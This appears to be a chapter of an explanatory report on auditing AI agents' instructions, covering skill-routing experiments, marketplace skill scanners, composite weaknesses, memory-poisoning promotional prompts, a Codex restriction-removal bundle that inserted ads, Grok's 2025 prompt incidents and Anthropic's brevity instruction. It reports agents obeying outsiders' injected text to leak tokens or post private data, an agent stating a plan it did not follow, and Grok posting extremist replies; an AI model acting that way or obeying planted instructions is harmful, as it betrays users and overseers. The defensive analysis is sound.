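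The result is good evidence against length as the main cause, but it could also have occurred because the relevant skills stood out as the only ones with readable descriptions once the others were placeholders. A control with readable text that could not be mistaken for a skill would help separate the two explanations. The ten tasks were also affected more than most, with recall of 18.6% compared with 27.4% for the full set.

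Telling the agent to plan its use of skills before starting helped less, raising recall from 18.6% to 44.6% on the same ten tasks. In one run, GLM-5 wrote that it would load three skills for a cruise-control task, opened only the first, and failed. An auditor therefore shouldn't accept an agent's stated plan as evidence that it read an instruction.

Claude Code would not show a model this whole list. The 1,000 names and descriptions come to roughly 36,000 tokens, and Claude Code caps the skill listing at about 2,000 tokens in a 200,000-token window. Judging by the placeholder experiment, dropping the descriptions of the least-used skills might help the agent open the skills it uses often. But a skill for a rare emergency would probably be among the first to lose its description.

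### Selecting skills before execution

If choosing skills competes with doing the task, a developer can separate the two. In this arrangement a selector reads the request and passes on at most five skills, and the working agent sees only those. It must still decide to open them. The researchers compared three selectors:

- A language model chooses from the full list.
- A search by embeddings returns the five skills whose descriptions are closest in meaning to the request.
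- In a hybrid of the two, a language model writes several search queries, the search collects candidates for each, and the model chooses among them.

The table shows the results with 1,000 additions. The tasks have 2.52 relevant skills on average.

| Selector | Loaded-skill recall | Tasks solved | Relevant skills shown to the agent | Median delay | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4% | 38.6% | 2.52 | None | 1.97 million |
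| Language model | 62.0% | 51.6% | 1.78 | 19 seconds | 547,000 |
| Embedding search | 58.6% | 46.5% | 1.85 | Not measured | 503,000 |
| Hybrid | 67.1% | 52.8% | 1.97 | 41 seconds | 554,000 |

The language model and the hybrid brought task success back to about its level before any irrelevant skills were added, and they cut token use by more than 70%. The delay is short compared with a run of about 17 minutes, but it would annoy someone waiting for a quick answer. With 10,000 irrelevant skills added, the hybrid still solved 50.4% of tasks, while embedding search fell to 41.5%.

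Even the hybrid left out more than a fifth of the relevant skills. The agent can't open a skill that the selector left out, whereas with the full list it could return to the list halfway through a task. The researchers suggest letting the selector revise its choice during the task, but they have not tested this.

Selection may work worse for prohibitions than it did in this benchmark, where the skills mostly help an agent do its job. The selector is prompted to choose the skills "most likely to be useful". A skill that only forbids something is rarely useful in that sense, so a selector could follow its prompt correctly and still leave the prohibition out.

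### Rewriting descriptions as the library grows

*Skill++* tests a different remedy, rewriting the name and description of each new skill when it is added to the library. A language model compares the new skill with the most similar existing one and writes a description that starts with how they differ. The description may claim only what the skill's body supports. The model then adds a short list of related tasks that the skill does not cover, and makes the name more specific if it resembles an earlier one.

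The researchers grew a library from 27 skills to 731 by adding skills chosen to resemble those already there. At each checkpoint, Claude Haiku 4.5 read the skills' names and descriptions and chose five skills for each request. With the original descriptions, the share of requests for which it chose every required skill fell from 92.5% at the first checkpoint, with 87 skills, to 36.4% at the last. With rewritten descriptions, the share at the last checkpoint was 76.3%. When the researchers added random skills instead of similar ones, the share fell only to 84.3% with the original descriptions.

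A required skill missing from the five chosen counts as an error, unless another of the five could do the same job. The table shows the errors in the full library.

| What happened | Original descriptions | Rewritten descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| A similar new skill took the required skill's place | 92 | 13 |
| Other skills filled the five places | 83 | 40 |
| Other or unclear | 25 | 9 |
| Total | 200 | 62 |

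In 19 of the 200 original errors, the skill that displaced the correct one had a description that misstated its contents. Rewriting the descriptions removed all 19 errors. Overstating what a skill does therefore harms other skills, because it draws requests meant for them. Language models assigned the causes, so the counts for each cause are less certain than the overall fall from 200 errors to 62.

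The researchers also installed the libraries in the Codex coding agent and scored the first five skills the agent named. With all 731 skills, rewriting raised the share of fully covered requests from 7.6% to 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The gain was much smaller for GPT-5.6 Sol, a stronger model, which went from 70.7% to 73.7%.

None of these selection scores shows that an agent would open the skills while working. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to return five skills, so it could not choose none, and the Codex test counted the skills that the agent named. In the cruise-control run, GLM-5 named three skills but opened only one. Better descriptions probably reduce wrong choices, but *Skill++* provides little evidence on whether they would prevent the runs in *Lost in Implicit Routing* where the agent loaded no skills.

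### A rule that exists only in a skill

Suppose a company forbids its coding agent to change the production database without first making a backup, and the rule appears only in a database skill. Even if the rule is clear, the skill is installed and no other instruction contradicts it, these experiments suggest that the company can't assume the agent will know the rule in any given run. An agent that never opens the skill won't see the rule. This is an inference, because the experiments measured whether agents opened skills that help with a task, and none isolated a safety rule.

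Reviewing the text can reveal some of the causes. *SkillReducer* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 55,315 public skills and found that 26.4% had no description, which leaves an agent almost nothing to match to a request. A reviewer could find those skills with a simple search. In *Lost in Implicit Routing*, however, the relevant skills kept the same text in every condition and only the number of other skills changed, so rereading the database skill would show nothing wrong with it.

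A developer can estimate how often a skill loads by repeating a request. Lee and colleagues plan to require 60 runs without a miss before they accept a task and skill for their main experiment. A skill that loaded only 95% of the time would load 60 times in a row with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%, so 60 straight successes are fairly good evidence of a higher rate. That evidence applies only to the request, library and software version tested. A job that depends on several skills is less reliable. Lee and colleagues calculate that if an agent opens each of four skills independently 60% of the time, it will open all four in only about 13% of runs.

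An auditor needs a log of the text that reached the model to learn whether the rule was present in a past run. Lee and colleagues count a skill as invoked when a tool call returns its instruction file to the agent or to a helper agent. In Claude Code this is normally a call to the skill tool, and in Codex it is a command that reads the file. Their definition includes partial reads, which suits a study of routing, but an auditor would need to know which part the agent read, since the rule about backups might be at the end of the file.

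| What to record | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The skill list as the model received it | Whether a selector or a space limit had removed the database skill or its description |
| The skill text that each call returned, with the file's version | Whether the agent read the rule, and in which wording |
| The time of each call, and which agent made it | Whether the acting agent had the rule before it changed the database |
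| Each compaction, and the text that returned afterwards | Whether the rule dropped out later in the session |
| The versions of the model and the agent software | Whether tests run earlier still apply |

Claude Code's InstructionsLoaded hook covers part of this for rules files, but the auditor also needs a record of the calls that open skills. The log doesn't show which skills an agent should have opened, and Lee and colleagues point out that deciding this requires a judgement about relevance. The judgement is easier when a rule is tied to a visible action. For example, the auditor can search the records for every command that changed the production database and check whether the text about backups was in the agent's context at that moment. If it wasn't, the company's rule was not in force during that run, even if the agent happened to make a backup.

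## Scanning public skills for hidden instructions

Developers can download skills from public marketplaces, but a skill's files may contain text or code that its description doesn't mention, so an agent may follow instructions its user doesn't know about. Marketplaces therefore run scanners, programs that label a skill safe or suspicious before anyone installs it. This is static auditing on a large scale, and the results depend heavily on the scanner.

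### Alert rates on two marketplaces

*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 distinct skills from three marketplaces and GitHub, where most skill authors keep their files.

| Source | Skills downloaded | Added after removing duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 16,755 | 16,755 |
| SkillsDirectory | 17,611 | 17,611 |
| Skills.sh | 125,928 | 112,231 |
| GitHub | 136,095 | 91,583 |

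The researchers gathered the scan reports that ClawHub and Skills.sh publish. They also scanned both marketplaces with Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner and a GPT-5.3 prompt that looks for risky behaviour, such as handling passwords. The table shows the share of skills that each scanner flagged. A dash means the comparison has no reports from that scanner for that marketplace.

| Scanner | ClawHub | Skills.sh |
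|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw scanner | 41.9% | – |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | – |
| agent-trust-hub | – | 13.8% |
| Snyk | – | 7.7% |
| Socket | – | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 prompt | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

ClawHub's skills may really be riskier, since 44% of them include a script, compared with 12–16% elsewhere. But even within Skills.sh, the highest alert rate is about seven times the lowest.

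All five scanners in the Skills.sh column examined the same 27,111 skills, which makes it possible to count how often they agreed.

| Scanners that flagged the skill | Skills |
|---|---|
| None | 18,709 |
| One | 6,032 |
| Two | 1,629 |
| Three | 540 |
| Four | 168 |
| All five | 33 |

Of the 8,402 skills with at least one alert, 72% had only one. The scanners do respond to some of the same features, because all five agreed on more skills than we would expect if their alerts were independent (fewer than one). Low agreement doesn't prove that the single alerts are false, because one scanner might look for exposed passwords and another for unsafe downloads, and both could be right.

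If one flagged skill is enough to flag a whole repository (a project's folder of files), repositories with more skills are more likely to be flagged. At least one scanner flagged 19% of the skills on Skills.sh, but 46% of the repositories contained a flagged skill. If each skill had an independent 19% chance of an alert, a repository with ten skills would have an 88% chance of at least one. A company that rejected every repository with an alert would therefore reject most large ones, whether or not they were harmful.

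### How a scanner examines a skill

Scanners use three main methods, often in combination. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses all three.

Pattern rules search a skill's files for wording or commands that match known dangerous forms. They are fast, but they may also flag harmless text, such as a security guide that quotes a dangerous command as something to avoid. Gandhi and colleagues' 41 rules try to exclude such quotations and negated instructions.

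Code analysis follows data through a skill's scripts. If a script downloads a web page, stores part of it in a variable and passes the variable to the command line, whoever wrote the page can choose what the user's computer runs. The analysis marks the page's text as untrusted, carries the mark through each assignment and function call, and raises an alert if marked text reaches a sensitive operation. Gandhi and colleagues' version can do this only for Python, JavaScript and shell scripts.

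In the third method, a language model reads the instructions and looks for places where outside content controls the agent's actions or where the skill bypasses the user's approval. This can catch a dangerous instruction that none of the patterns cover. The model has no tools, so an instruction hidden in the skill can't make it run anything.

Gandhi and colleagues added a validation step in which a verifier model checks each suspected problem against the files. To count as a problem, the behaviour must be a working part of the skill, outside content must be able to reach it, and the result must exceed what the user authorised. The verifier has to quote evidence for each condition, and the scanner discards quotations that it can't find in the files.

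The table shows how these components performed on 390 harmful and 166 harmless skills from a benchmark called SkillTrustBench.

| Components | Harmful skills found | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and code analysis | 68.2% | 27.7% |
| Model reading | 94.2% | 6.9% |
| All three methods | 96.5% | 33.5% |
| All three, then validation | 96.0% | 4.6% |
| Model reading, then validation | 95.8% | 4.6% |

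Validation removed most of the false alarms and almost none of the real problems. With validation, the pattern rules and code analysis added only 0.2 percentage points to recall. They may matter more outside the benchmark, because code analysis found 14 of the 53 problems that human analysts confirmed when the researchers scanned popular public skills.

People who want to hide an instruction can evade scanners. Gandhi and colleagues did not test their scanner against deliberate deception, so its benchmark scores are not evidence that it would stop a determined attacker.

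### Why most alerts are false when harmful skills are rare

Holzbauer and colleagues found no reliable public collection of labelled skills for measuring a scanner's precision and recall, and could not locate labelled datasets promised in earlier papers. Gandhi and colleagues used two newer benchmarks, but most of the harmful skills in them are deliberately malicious, so the benchmarks are a poor test of whether a scanner can find an honest author's mistake.

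The benchmarks also contain a far higher share of harmful skills than a marketplace does. SkillTrustBench labels 70% of its skills malicious or suspicious. *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask* (Sanko and Tian, 2026) cites a study of public registries that confirmed 157 of 98,380 skills (0.16%) as malicious.

This lowers precision, as with rare conflicts between rules. In the main comparison by Gandhi and colleagues, their scanner found 95.9% of the harmful skills in the benchmark and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless ones. The table applies these rates to the registries.

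| | Benchmark | Registries |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful skills | 390 | 157 |
| Harmless skills | 166 | 98,223 |
| Correct alerts | 374 | 151 |
| False alarms | 7 | 4,145 |
| Precision | 98% | 3.5% |

The scanner is equally accurate in both columns, but in the registries a reviewer would have to examine about 28 alerts to find one malicious skill. The 157 malicious skills are only the confirmed cases, so the true number could be higher. Even if it were ten times as high, precision would be only 27%.

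The calculation uses the benchmark's false-alarm rate, which may not hold for ordinary skills. Gandhi and colleagues also scanned 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. The scanner reported 59 problems in 43 skills, and three outside analysts confirmed 53 of the problems, a precision of 90%. The six rejected reports concerned at most six skills, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, roughly a tenth of the benchmark rate. The scan also used a different language model.

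Precision was high partly because this scan targeted unintended weaknesses, which are much more common than malicious skills. None of the affected skills was malicious, and the analysts rated 41 of the 53 problems as low severity. One skill has the agent build a software feature from a public request without approval, which gives whoever wrote the request considerable influence over what the agent does. A developer might accept that risk in a test project but not in one that holds customers' data.

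Recall on these public skills is less certain. The analysts read 52 skills in full and found nine problems, eight of which the scanner had reported. But those skills came from repositories where the scanner had already found confirmed problems, so the sample probably overstates its recall.

An alert can also be nearly useless if a scanner flags almost everything. Sanko and Tian found that NVIDIA's SkillSpector, with its model analysis switched on, flagged 90% of skills sampled because they had a line that loosened human oversight, 79% of those sampled for a line that tightened it, and 85% of those sampled for a line that did neither.

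### Checking an alert against the surrounding project

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many false alarms occur because scanners analyze a skill without the project it belongs to. For example, a skill that reads stored passwords looks alarming on its own but could be reasonable in a password manager's repository.

They selected skills that both the Cisco scanner and their GPT-5.3 prompt had rated as high risk, which gave 8,153 skill-repository pairs. They drew 3,000 pairs at random and could download the repositories for 2,887. A language model then judged whether each repository's documentation and code fitted the skill and whether the repository looked malicious. They gave the model only excerpts of the instructions, the documentation and up to three other files to limit costs, which came to about $24 for the whole exercise.

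Both scanners had flagged every skill in the sample. In about 72% of cases, the skill's subject matched the repository's at least moderately well, and only 15 combinations (0.52%) remained suspicious at the end. This suggests that agreement between two scanners is weak evidence of harm.

The 0.52% covers only combinations where the skill fitted the repository, the repository itself looked suspicious, and it wasn't a security tool, so the figure is not the share of alerts that were correct. A harmful skill slipped into a legitimate project might fit the project badly and so fall outside this definition. Another 121 combinations (4.2%) had weak overall support from their repositories, and Holzbauer and colleagues report no separate manual check of these.

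Two researchers inspected a random sample of 20 flagged repositories. Two of the repositories had disappeared, and both researchers judged the other 18 harmless. This gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 19% for the harmful share, so the sample supports the claim that most alerts were false but can't confirm a figure as low as 0.52%.

The method also could not cover ClawHub, which had the highest alert rates, because its skills have no surrounding GitHub repository. A reviewer of ClawHub skills would need other evidence of what each skill is for.

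A skill can also change after a scanner approves it. Skills.sh sends users to the author's GitHub repository to download skills instead of storing its own copies. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 marketplace skills that pointed to seven abandoned repositories whose account names a stranger could have claimed, and people had downloaded one of these skills 2,032 times. The researchers reserved the account names to prevent takeovers and told the marketplaces. An approval should therefore specify the exact version the reviewer examined, and the developer should install that version.

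### Weaknesses that arise only in combination

Even a perfect scan of each skill would miss some dangers. Gandhi and colleagues call a weakness composite if it arises when two or more skills interact, though each is harmless or poses only minor risks on its own. In one of their examples, a backup skill copies private keys into a shared folder. A debugging skill by another author uploads recent files from that folder to a public site, on the assumption that it contains only diagnostic files. Each skill has a legitimate purpose, but an agent that uses the backup skill and then the debugging skill could publish the keys.

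These skills need not conflict in the sense used for the TodoWrite rules, because the agent can follow both. The auditor is looking for a path along which information or authority can travel, and the scanner searches for one in four steps:

1. It lists what each skill can do, such as read sensitive data, take in text from strangers or send data over the network.
2. It draws a link from one skill to another if the first skill's output can reach the second, for example through a shared file or a call by name. A language model proposes further links for information that the agent could carry between skills in its conversation.
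3. Seven rules search this network for dangerous arrangements. One looks for a path from a skill that reads sensitive data to a skill that sends data out. A path can have up to six links, so the search can find chains of several skills that a comparison of pairs would miss.
4. A verifier model checks the path u₁ → u₂ → … → uₖ. For every link, the first skill must produce the information, the second must use it, and the agent must be able to carry it across without the user choosing it. The final action must also exceed what the user authorised.

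The researchers tested the method on 1,325 sets of skills adapted from a benchmark called SCR-Bench, and 668 of the sets were risky. They compared the method with SkillsGuard, an existing scanner, and with a language model that read each set without a map of the links.

| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Gandhi and colleagues' scanner | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| SkillsGuard, pattern rules | 88.6% | 82.5% |
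| SkillsGuard, model rating of high risk | 89.9% | 74.7% |
| SkillsGuard, model rating of "needs review" or higher | 75.6% | 99.3% |
| Language model alone | 64.5% | 98.4% |

The language model alone found nearly every risky set but also flagged 55% of the harmless ones. The map of links seems to help mainly by giving the verifier a specific claim to check.

Model-proposed links were also essential. Without them, the scanner found 55% of the risky sets in a subset of 485, with no false alarms. Adding them raised recall to 99%, but the scanner also flagged 7% of the harmless sets. Validation then cut the false alarm rate to 2.4% and lowered recall to 95%.

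Half of these sets were risky, but risky sets are rarer in a real collection, so the base-rate problem applies there too. The scanner wrongly flagged 9 of the 657 harmless benchmark sets, or 1.4%. At that rate, it would raise about 17,000 false alarms across the 1.26 million or so possible pairs of the 1,587 public skills, though the actual number would presumably be far lower because most of the pairs are unrelated.

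Gandhi and colleagues ran the scanner on the public collection and, with their analysts, identified two composite weaknesses. They don't report how many other candidates the analysts rejected, so the precision of the search is unknown. The number of composite weaknesses it missed is also unknown.

The first weakness involves a skill that retrieves past conversations and another that posts messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. Text from an outsider in an old conversation could lead the agent to post private information. The second involves a skill that monitors news feeds and a diagnostic skill that holds an access token, a kind of password for an online service. Text in a feed could lead the agent to send the token to a stranger.

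The researchers tested both weaknesses in an isolated environment with fake secrets. GPT-5.2-Codex took the harmful action in 2 of 12 runs for the first weakness and 5 of 12 for the second. GLM-5 took it in 7 and 6 of 12 runs, respectively. Scanning each of the four skills separately had found nothing wrong.

These results show that composite weaknesses exist in popular public skills, but they don't show that many users are exposed to them. The researchers treated all 1,587 skills as if one person had installed them, which few people would do. The skills in the first case came from different developers, but both skills in the second came from the same repository, so someone might well install them together.

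An auditor can often fix a composite weakness without rewriting both skills. In the Slack case, the scanner's repair module recommended a different messaging skill whose sending tool has its own approval setting. The agent could still retrieve old conversations, but it would need the user's permission to post. Gandhi and colleagues consider telling the agent to ask for confirmation only a partial fix, because an agent that obeys an outsider's text may also ignore that instruction.

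The researchers recommended changes for the 53 confirmed single-skill problems and the two composite ones. For 47 of these 55 problems, the change stopped the test attack in all three trials and left the skill's normal task working. Six changes gave partial protection, and the researchers could not test the other two.

### Promotional text in assistants' memories

Hidden instructions can also reach an assistant without a skill. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days. It found about 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional text in an assistant's memory.

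Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on company websites, which open the visitor's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt contains the expected request for a summary of the page, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or an authority on some subject. If the assistant saves this, it may favour the company weeks later, when the visitor asks for advice on something else. The most aggressive prompts contained complete marketing copy.

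The companies were all real businesses in fields including health, finance and law, and one was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the practice to free tools that website owners can install, which are marketed as a way to improve visibility in AI answers.

The count measures attempts, since Microsoft did not report how many assistants saved the text or changed their recommendations. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour people had reported earlier. It doesn't say how many links it examined, so we can't tell from its figures what share of such buttons contain a hidden request.

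A skill scanner would miss this text because it is in a web link and later perhaps in the assistant's memory. Microsoft recommends searching email and chat messages for links to assistants with prompts that contain words such as "remember" or "trusted". Like other pattern rules, this could also flag honest prompts that contain the same words.

Users of most assistants can also read their saved memories in the settings. But if a memory calls a company a trusted source, its wording may not show whether the user or someone else asked for it. An auditor could tell more easily if the assistant stored the link or conversation that produced each memory.

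### Advertisements in a coding agent's trusted instructions

El Comercio's *‘Prompt Adware’, la nueva amenaza de seguridad empresarial* reports that the security company Check Point found hidden promotion while analysing Haiou, a bundle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex that is meant to remove the model's restrictions. Haiou changed Codex's global instructions, which persist across sessions. When a user typed an ordinary greeting, Codex displayed advertisements for another company's AI service.

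People who installed Haiou presumably expected it to change the agent's instructions, but not to add advertising. The advertisements were therefore a hidden override, even though the users chose the bundle themselves. An operator can also write a hidden override into its own assistant's system prompt, and an outside reviewer may then have no file to scan.

El Comercio reports that the researchers saw no theft of company data. When they tried the bundle on Claude Code, it recognised the attempt and refused to follow the instructions. The article doesn't say how many trials they ran or whether a differently worded instruction would have worked.

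A behavioural audit could easily miss these advertisements. A tester who gave Codex a hundred programming tasks without greeting it might not trigger one. Check Point recommends monitoring changes to agents' configuration files and global instructions. If a company keeps an approved copy of those files, an ordinary file comparison will show any added text, even if nobody knows which message activates it. The comparison won't reveal problems already in the approved copy, so someone still has to read that copy before approving it.

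## Changes to Grok's instructions in 2025 and what outsiders could check

Check Point found Haiou's advertisements in files that it could inspect. Outsiders usually have no such files when a company changes the instructions of its own online assistant, as happened twice in 2025 with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok replies publicly on the social network X when users mention its account, so anyone could see what it did, but most of what people learned about the cause of its behavior came from xAI.

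### May 2025: one political topic in unrelated replies

On Wednesday 14 May 2025, Grok began answering innocuous questions with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, as Gizmodo reported. The next evening, xAI said in a statement quoted by Neowin that someone had modified the reply bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on the Wednesday. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI said violated its internal policies.

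xAI did not name the person or print the added text. It said that whoever made the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompts. The statement gives a start time but no end time. Grok told some users that its instructions required it to treat the claim as real, but a language model can invent an account of its own prompt, so this was weak evidence.

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources. The Decoder (2025) reports that Grok also questioned the Holocaust death toll around the time of the May incident, and that xAI did not say whether the same change was responsible. Someone with the text of the change could have tested this by running Grok with and without it.

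xAI promised three remedies. It would add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for problems that its automated systems missed. It would also publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where, in the words that IT-Online quotes, the public could "give feedback to every prompt change".

### July 2025: extremist posts

Less than two months later, there was a worse incident, and the published prompts seemed to show its cause. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reported that xAI had updated the public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Grok then posted antisemitic comments, invoked Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". eWeek reports that it also allegedly insulted Turkey's president, and that Turkish authorities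 then opened a criminal investigation and a court restricted access to Grok's content.

Two days after Czopek's article, xAI gave a different explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. xAI said that at about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, an update to an "upstream code path" (software that runs before the reply bot itself) added deprecated instructions to Grok. The update was live for 16 hours, until xAI temporarily disabled the bot at about 3 PM on 8 July. xAI said it noticed the problem that morning, so the bot must have stayed online for roughly three hours or more afterwards.

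xAI said it had run "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the responsible text. Willison (2025), a software developer, reproduced the three lines that it named on his blog. In paraphrase, they told Grok:

- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct;
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- to reply like a human and keep it engaging, without repeating information already in the post.

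None of these lines mentions Hitler or Jews, and the second and third resemble ordinary advice on style. Matching the tone of a post is harmless in a thread about football, but in a thread of hate speech it means writing more hate speech. A reviewer who didn't consider which threads the line would apply to could easily miss this unintended scope. In its apology, as quoted by The Post Millennial, xAI described Grok as having become susceptible to what users had already posted, which is consistent with this reading.

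The line Czopek quoted from the published instructions is not among the three. It may still have contributed, because xAI claimed only to have found the "main culprits".

### What xAI claimed and what others could verify

| Question | May 2025, according to xAI | July 2025, according to xAI | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| What text changed? | A directive on one political topic, not printed | Three lines from a set of deprecated instructions | Whether text on GitHub had changed |
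| Who approved it? | Nobody; an unnamed person bypassed review | Not stated | Nothing |
| How long was it live? | From about 3:15 AM on 14 May, no end time | 16 hours from about 11 PM on 7 July | When the strange replies appeared |
| How did it come to light? | Not explained, but users saw the replies | xAI observed bad responses the next morning | The public replies |
| How did xAI identify the lines? | Not explained | By ablations, with no results published | Nothing without the inputs and results |

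Outsiders could use the dates of Grok's public replies to check the start time xAI gave. If Grok had begun raising South Africa on 13 May, that time would have been wrong. But the record was not fully independent of the company, because Grok and X had the same owner. Posts could also be deleted, as the "MechaHitler" reference was after it had spread widely.

Outsiders also couldn't check whether the July instructions were old. xAI called them deprecated, while eWeek described the update as adding new instructions. Both could be true if the text was old but new to the running system. However, the first description suggests that xAI may have forgotten to remove old code, and the second that it may have chosen a more provocative style. Only xAI's internal version history could show which happened.

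xAI described the cause as independent of the underlying language model. This may be true in the sense that nobody had retrained the model that week. It doesn't mean that the same lines would have the same effect on any model, and experiments with advertising instructions, described below, show large differences between models given identical text.

### How an ablation works

An ablation to find the cause of an incident starts from inputs that produced the bad behaviour. If r(P) is the share of bad replies to them under the full prompt P, and r(P∖{i}) is the share once the tester has removed line i, the measured effect of that line is

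Δᵢ = r(P) − r(P∖{i}).

Suppose 40% of Grok's replies to a set of hostile threads are extremist, but the share falls to 3% when the tester removes the line about offending people. The measured effect of that line is then 37 percentage points. The tester has to give Grok the whole thread, because another suspect line concerns the thread's tone.

Removing one line at a time can give misleading results if lines interact. The table shows two invented cases, each with one line about tone and one about giving offence.

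| Lines left in the prompt | Extremist replies if both lines are needed | Extremist replies if either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 40% | 40% |
| Tone only | 3% | 38% |
| Offence only | 2% | 39% |
| Neither | 1% | 1% |

If both lines are needed, removing either one lowers the rate by 37 or 38 points. These two effects add up to 75 points, although the lines together cause only 39. If either line is enough, removing one lowers the rate by only 1 or 2 points, so a tester might conclude that both are harmless. The tester has to remove both at once to see their effect. Three lines give eight versions of the prompt, but 20 lines give more than a million, so a tester with a long prompt can try only a few combinations.

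Language models' responses also vary from run to run. Under the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a fall in how often a behavior occurs from 60% to 10% takes about 15 runs with each version, while detecting a fall from 2% to 1% takes about 2,300. Testing a 20-line prompt for the smaller fall would take 21 versions and roughly 48,000 runs, which could be worth paying for if the behavior is praising Hitler. With 20 lines to test, about one harmless line would appear to matter by chance at the 5% level, so the tester should repeat any positive result on new inputs.

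Removing a line also shortens the prompt and moves later lines forward, and several experiments have found that position affects which instruction a model follows. Replacing the line with neutral text of the same length is a better control.

xAI published no inputs, rates or numbers of runs from its July ablations. Its explanation is plausible, but we can't tell whether each of the three lines did harm on its own or only in combination with the others.

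### A brevity instruction that passed its tests

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes an ablation in more detail. In spring 2026, users complained that Claude Code had become worse, and Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes.

| Change | Live in 2026 | What users experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Less intelligent responses |
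| A bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for an hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetfulness and repetition |
| A new system prompt instruction to be brief | 16 to 20 April | Worse coding |

The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task required more detail. Anthropic added it because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, tended to be verbose. The company tested the change for several weeks and saw no decline on the evaluations it ran, so it released the instruction with the model.

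While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the system prompt and tested the results on a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction in its next release. The first round of testing had missed the problem because of its choice of tasks, so removing lines and rerunning those original evaluations would presumably have found nothing either.

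The evidence against the instruction is fairly weak. Anthropic doesn't report how many evaluations it ran or how much their scores vary by chance, and in a large enough set, at least one score is likely to fall somewhat by chance. The drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic also attributes the harm to the instruction in combination with other prompt changes, so the instruction might have been harmless in the earlier prompt. Withdrawing it was still sensible, because a slightly wordier assistant does little harm.

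The instruction also had unintended scope. Anthropic was preparing the prompt for Opus 4.7, but the change also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The company has since added guidance to its CLAUDE.md that changes meant for one model should apply only to that model. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, continue its ablations, and release riskier changes gradually.

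A user could hardly have worked this out alone. The complaints began in early March, about six weeks before the brevity instruction existed, and the three changes affected different users at different times. Even a user who suspected the prompt would have struggled to measure the effect. Detecting a fall in Claude Code's success rate from 70% to 67% on some set of tasks would take about 3,750 tasks with each version, or somewhat fewer if both versions attempted the same tasks. Anthropic could not reproduce the problems at first, partly because not all of its staff were using the public version.

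An audit of the instructions would have found at most one of the three causes, because the other two, the reasoning setting and the deletion bug, were elsewhere in the software.

### What published prompts allow

Anthropic had been publishing the main prompts for its Claude apps since 2024, although Neowin describes xAI as the first frontier AI company to publish its system prompts. Anyone can do a static audit of published prompts by searching the text for contradictions, as Mason did with the prompts of coding agents, and by comparing two versions to see which lines changed. Czopek could quote Grok's new instruction within days, whereas in May, before xAI had published its prompts, reporters had only the company's description.

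Outsiders can also experiment with a published prompt. A developer with API access to the same model can supply the prompt, then remove a line and compare the replies. If a behaviour appears only when the line is present, the line can cause it. Finding no difference is weaker evidence, because the company's own system may include something that the developer's copy lacks.

There are several reasons why the published prompt may not be the whole text in force:

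- Software can add instructions at run time. xAI said this happened in July, when its upstream code inserted deprecated instructions.
- One company can run several assistants with different prompts. Grok's reply bot on X need not have the same instructions as the Grok app, and the prompts that Anthropic publishes for its apps do not cover Claude Code.
- Some instructions reach the model outside the main prompt. Mason found that Anthropic had moved many of Claude Code's tool definitions into a separate field of the request.
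- The published copy can be out of date, or a company can test a different version on some of its users.

Before the July incident, xAI had promised that the public could review every prompt change. If the deprecated lines were missing from GitHub when they took effect, readers who checked the published prompt that night would not have seen the text that xAI later blamed. They would have found another provocative line and might have blamed that instead.

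Publishing the instructions also doesn't give the public a say before a change takes effect. A company could publish each change a day before using it, but xAI promised only to let people comment.

### What federal buyers can ask for

Customers may be able to get more information than the public. The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets rules for US federal agencies that buy language models. It implements an executive order that requires these models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The order bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan judgements in a model's outputs, unless a user prompts those judgements or can readily see them.

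Agencies do not have to ask vendors for system prompts. The memo has two levels of disclosure:

| Level | What agencies request |
|---|---|
| Minimum, required in every solicitation for a language model | An acceptable use policy; summary documents about the model, system or data; guidance for users; a way to report bad outputs |
| Enhanced, at the agency's discretion | Further details, which can include system-level prompts, content filters, bias tests and changes made by a reseller |

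At the enhanced level, the memo emphasizes instructions on how the model should respond when reliable information is incomplete, contradictory or open to interpretation. An agency that buys through a reseller may still have trouble getting the text because, according to the memo, access depends on whether the original developer is willing to cooperate. The memo doesn't apply to national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

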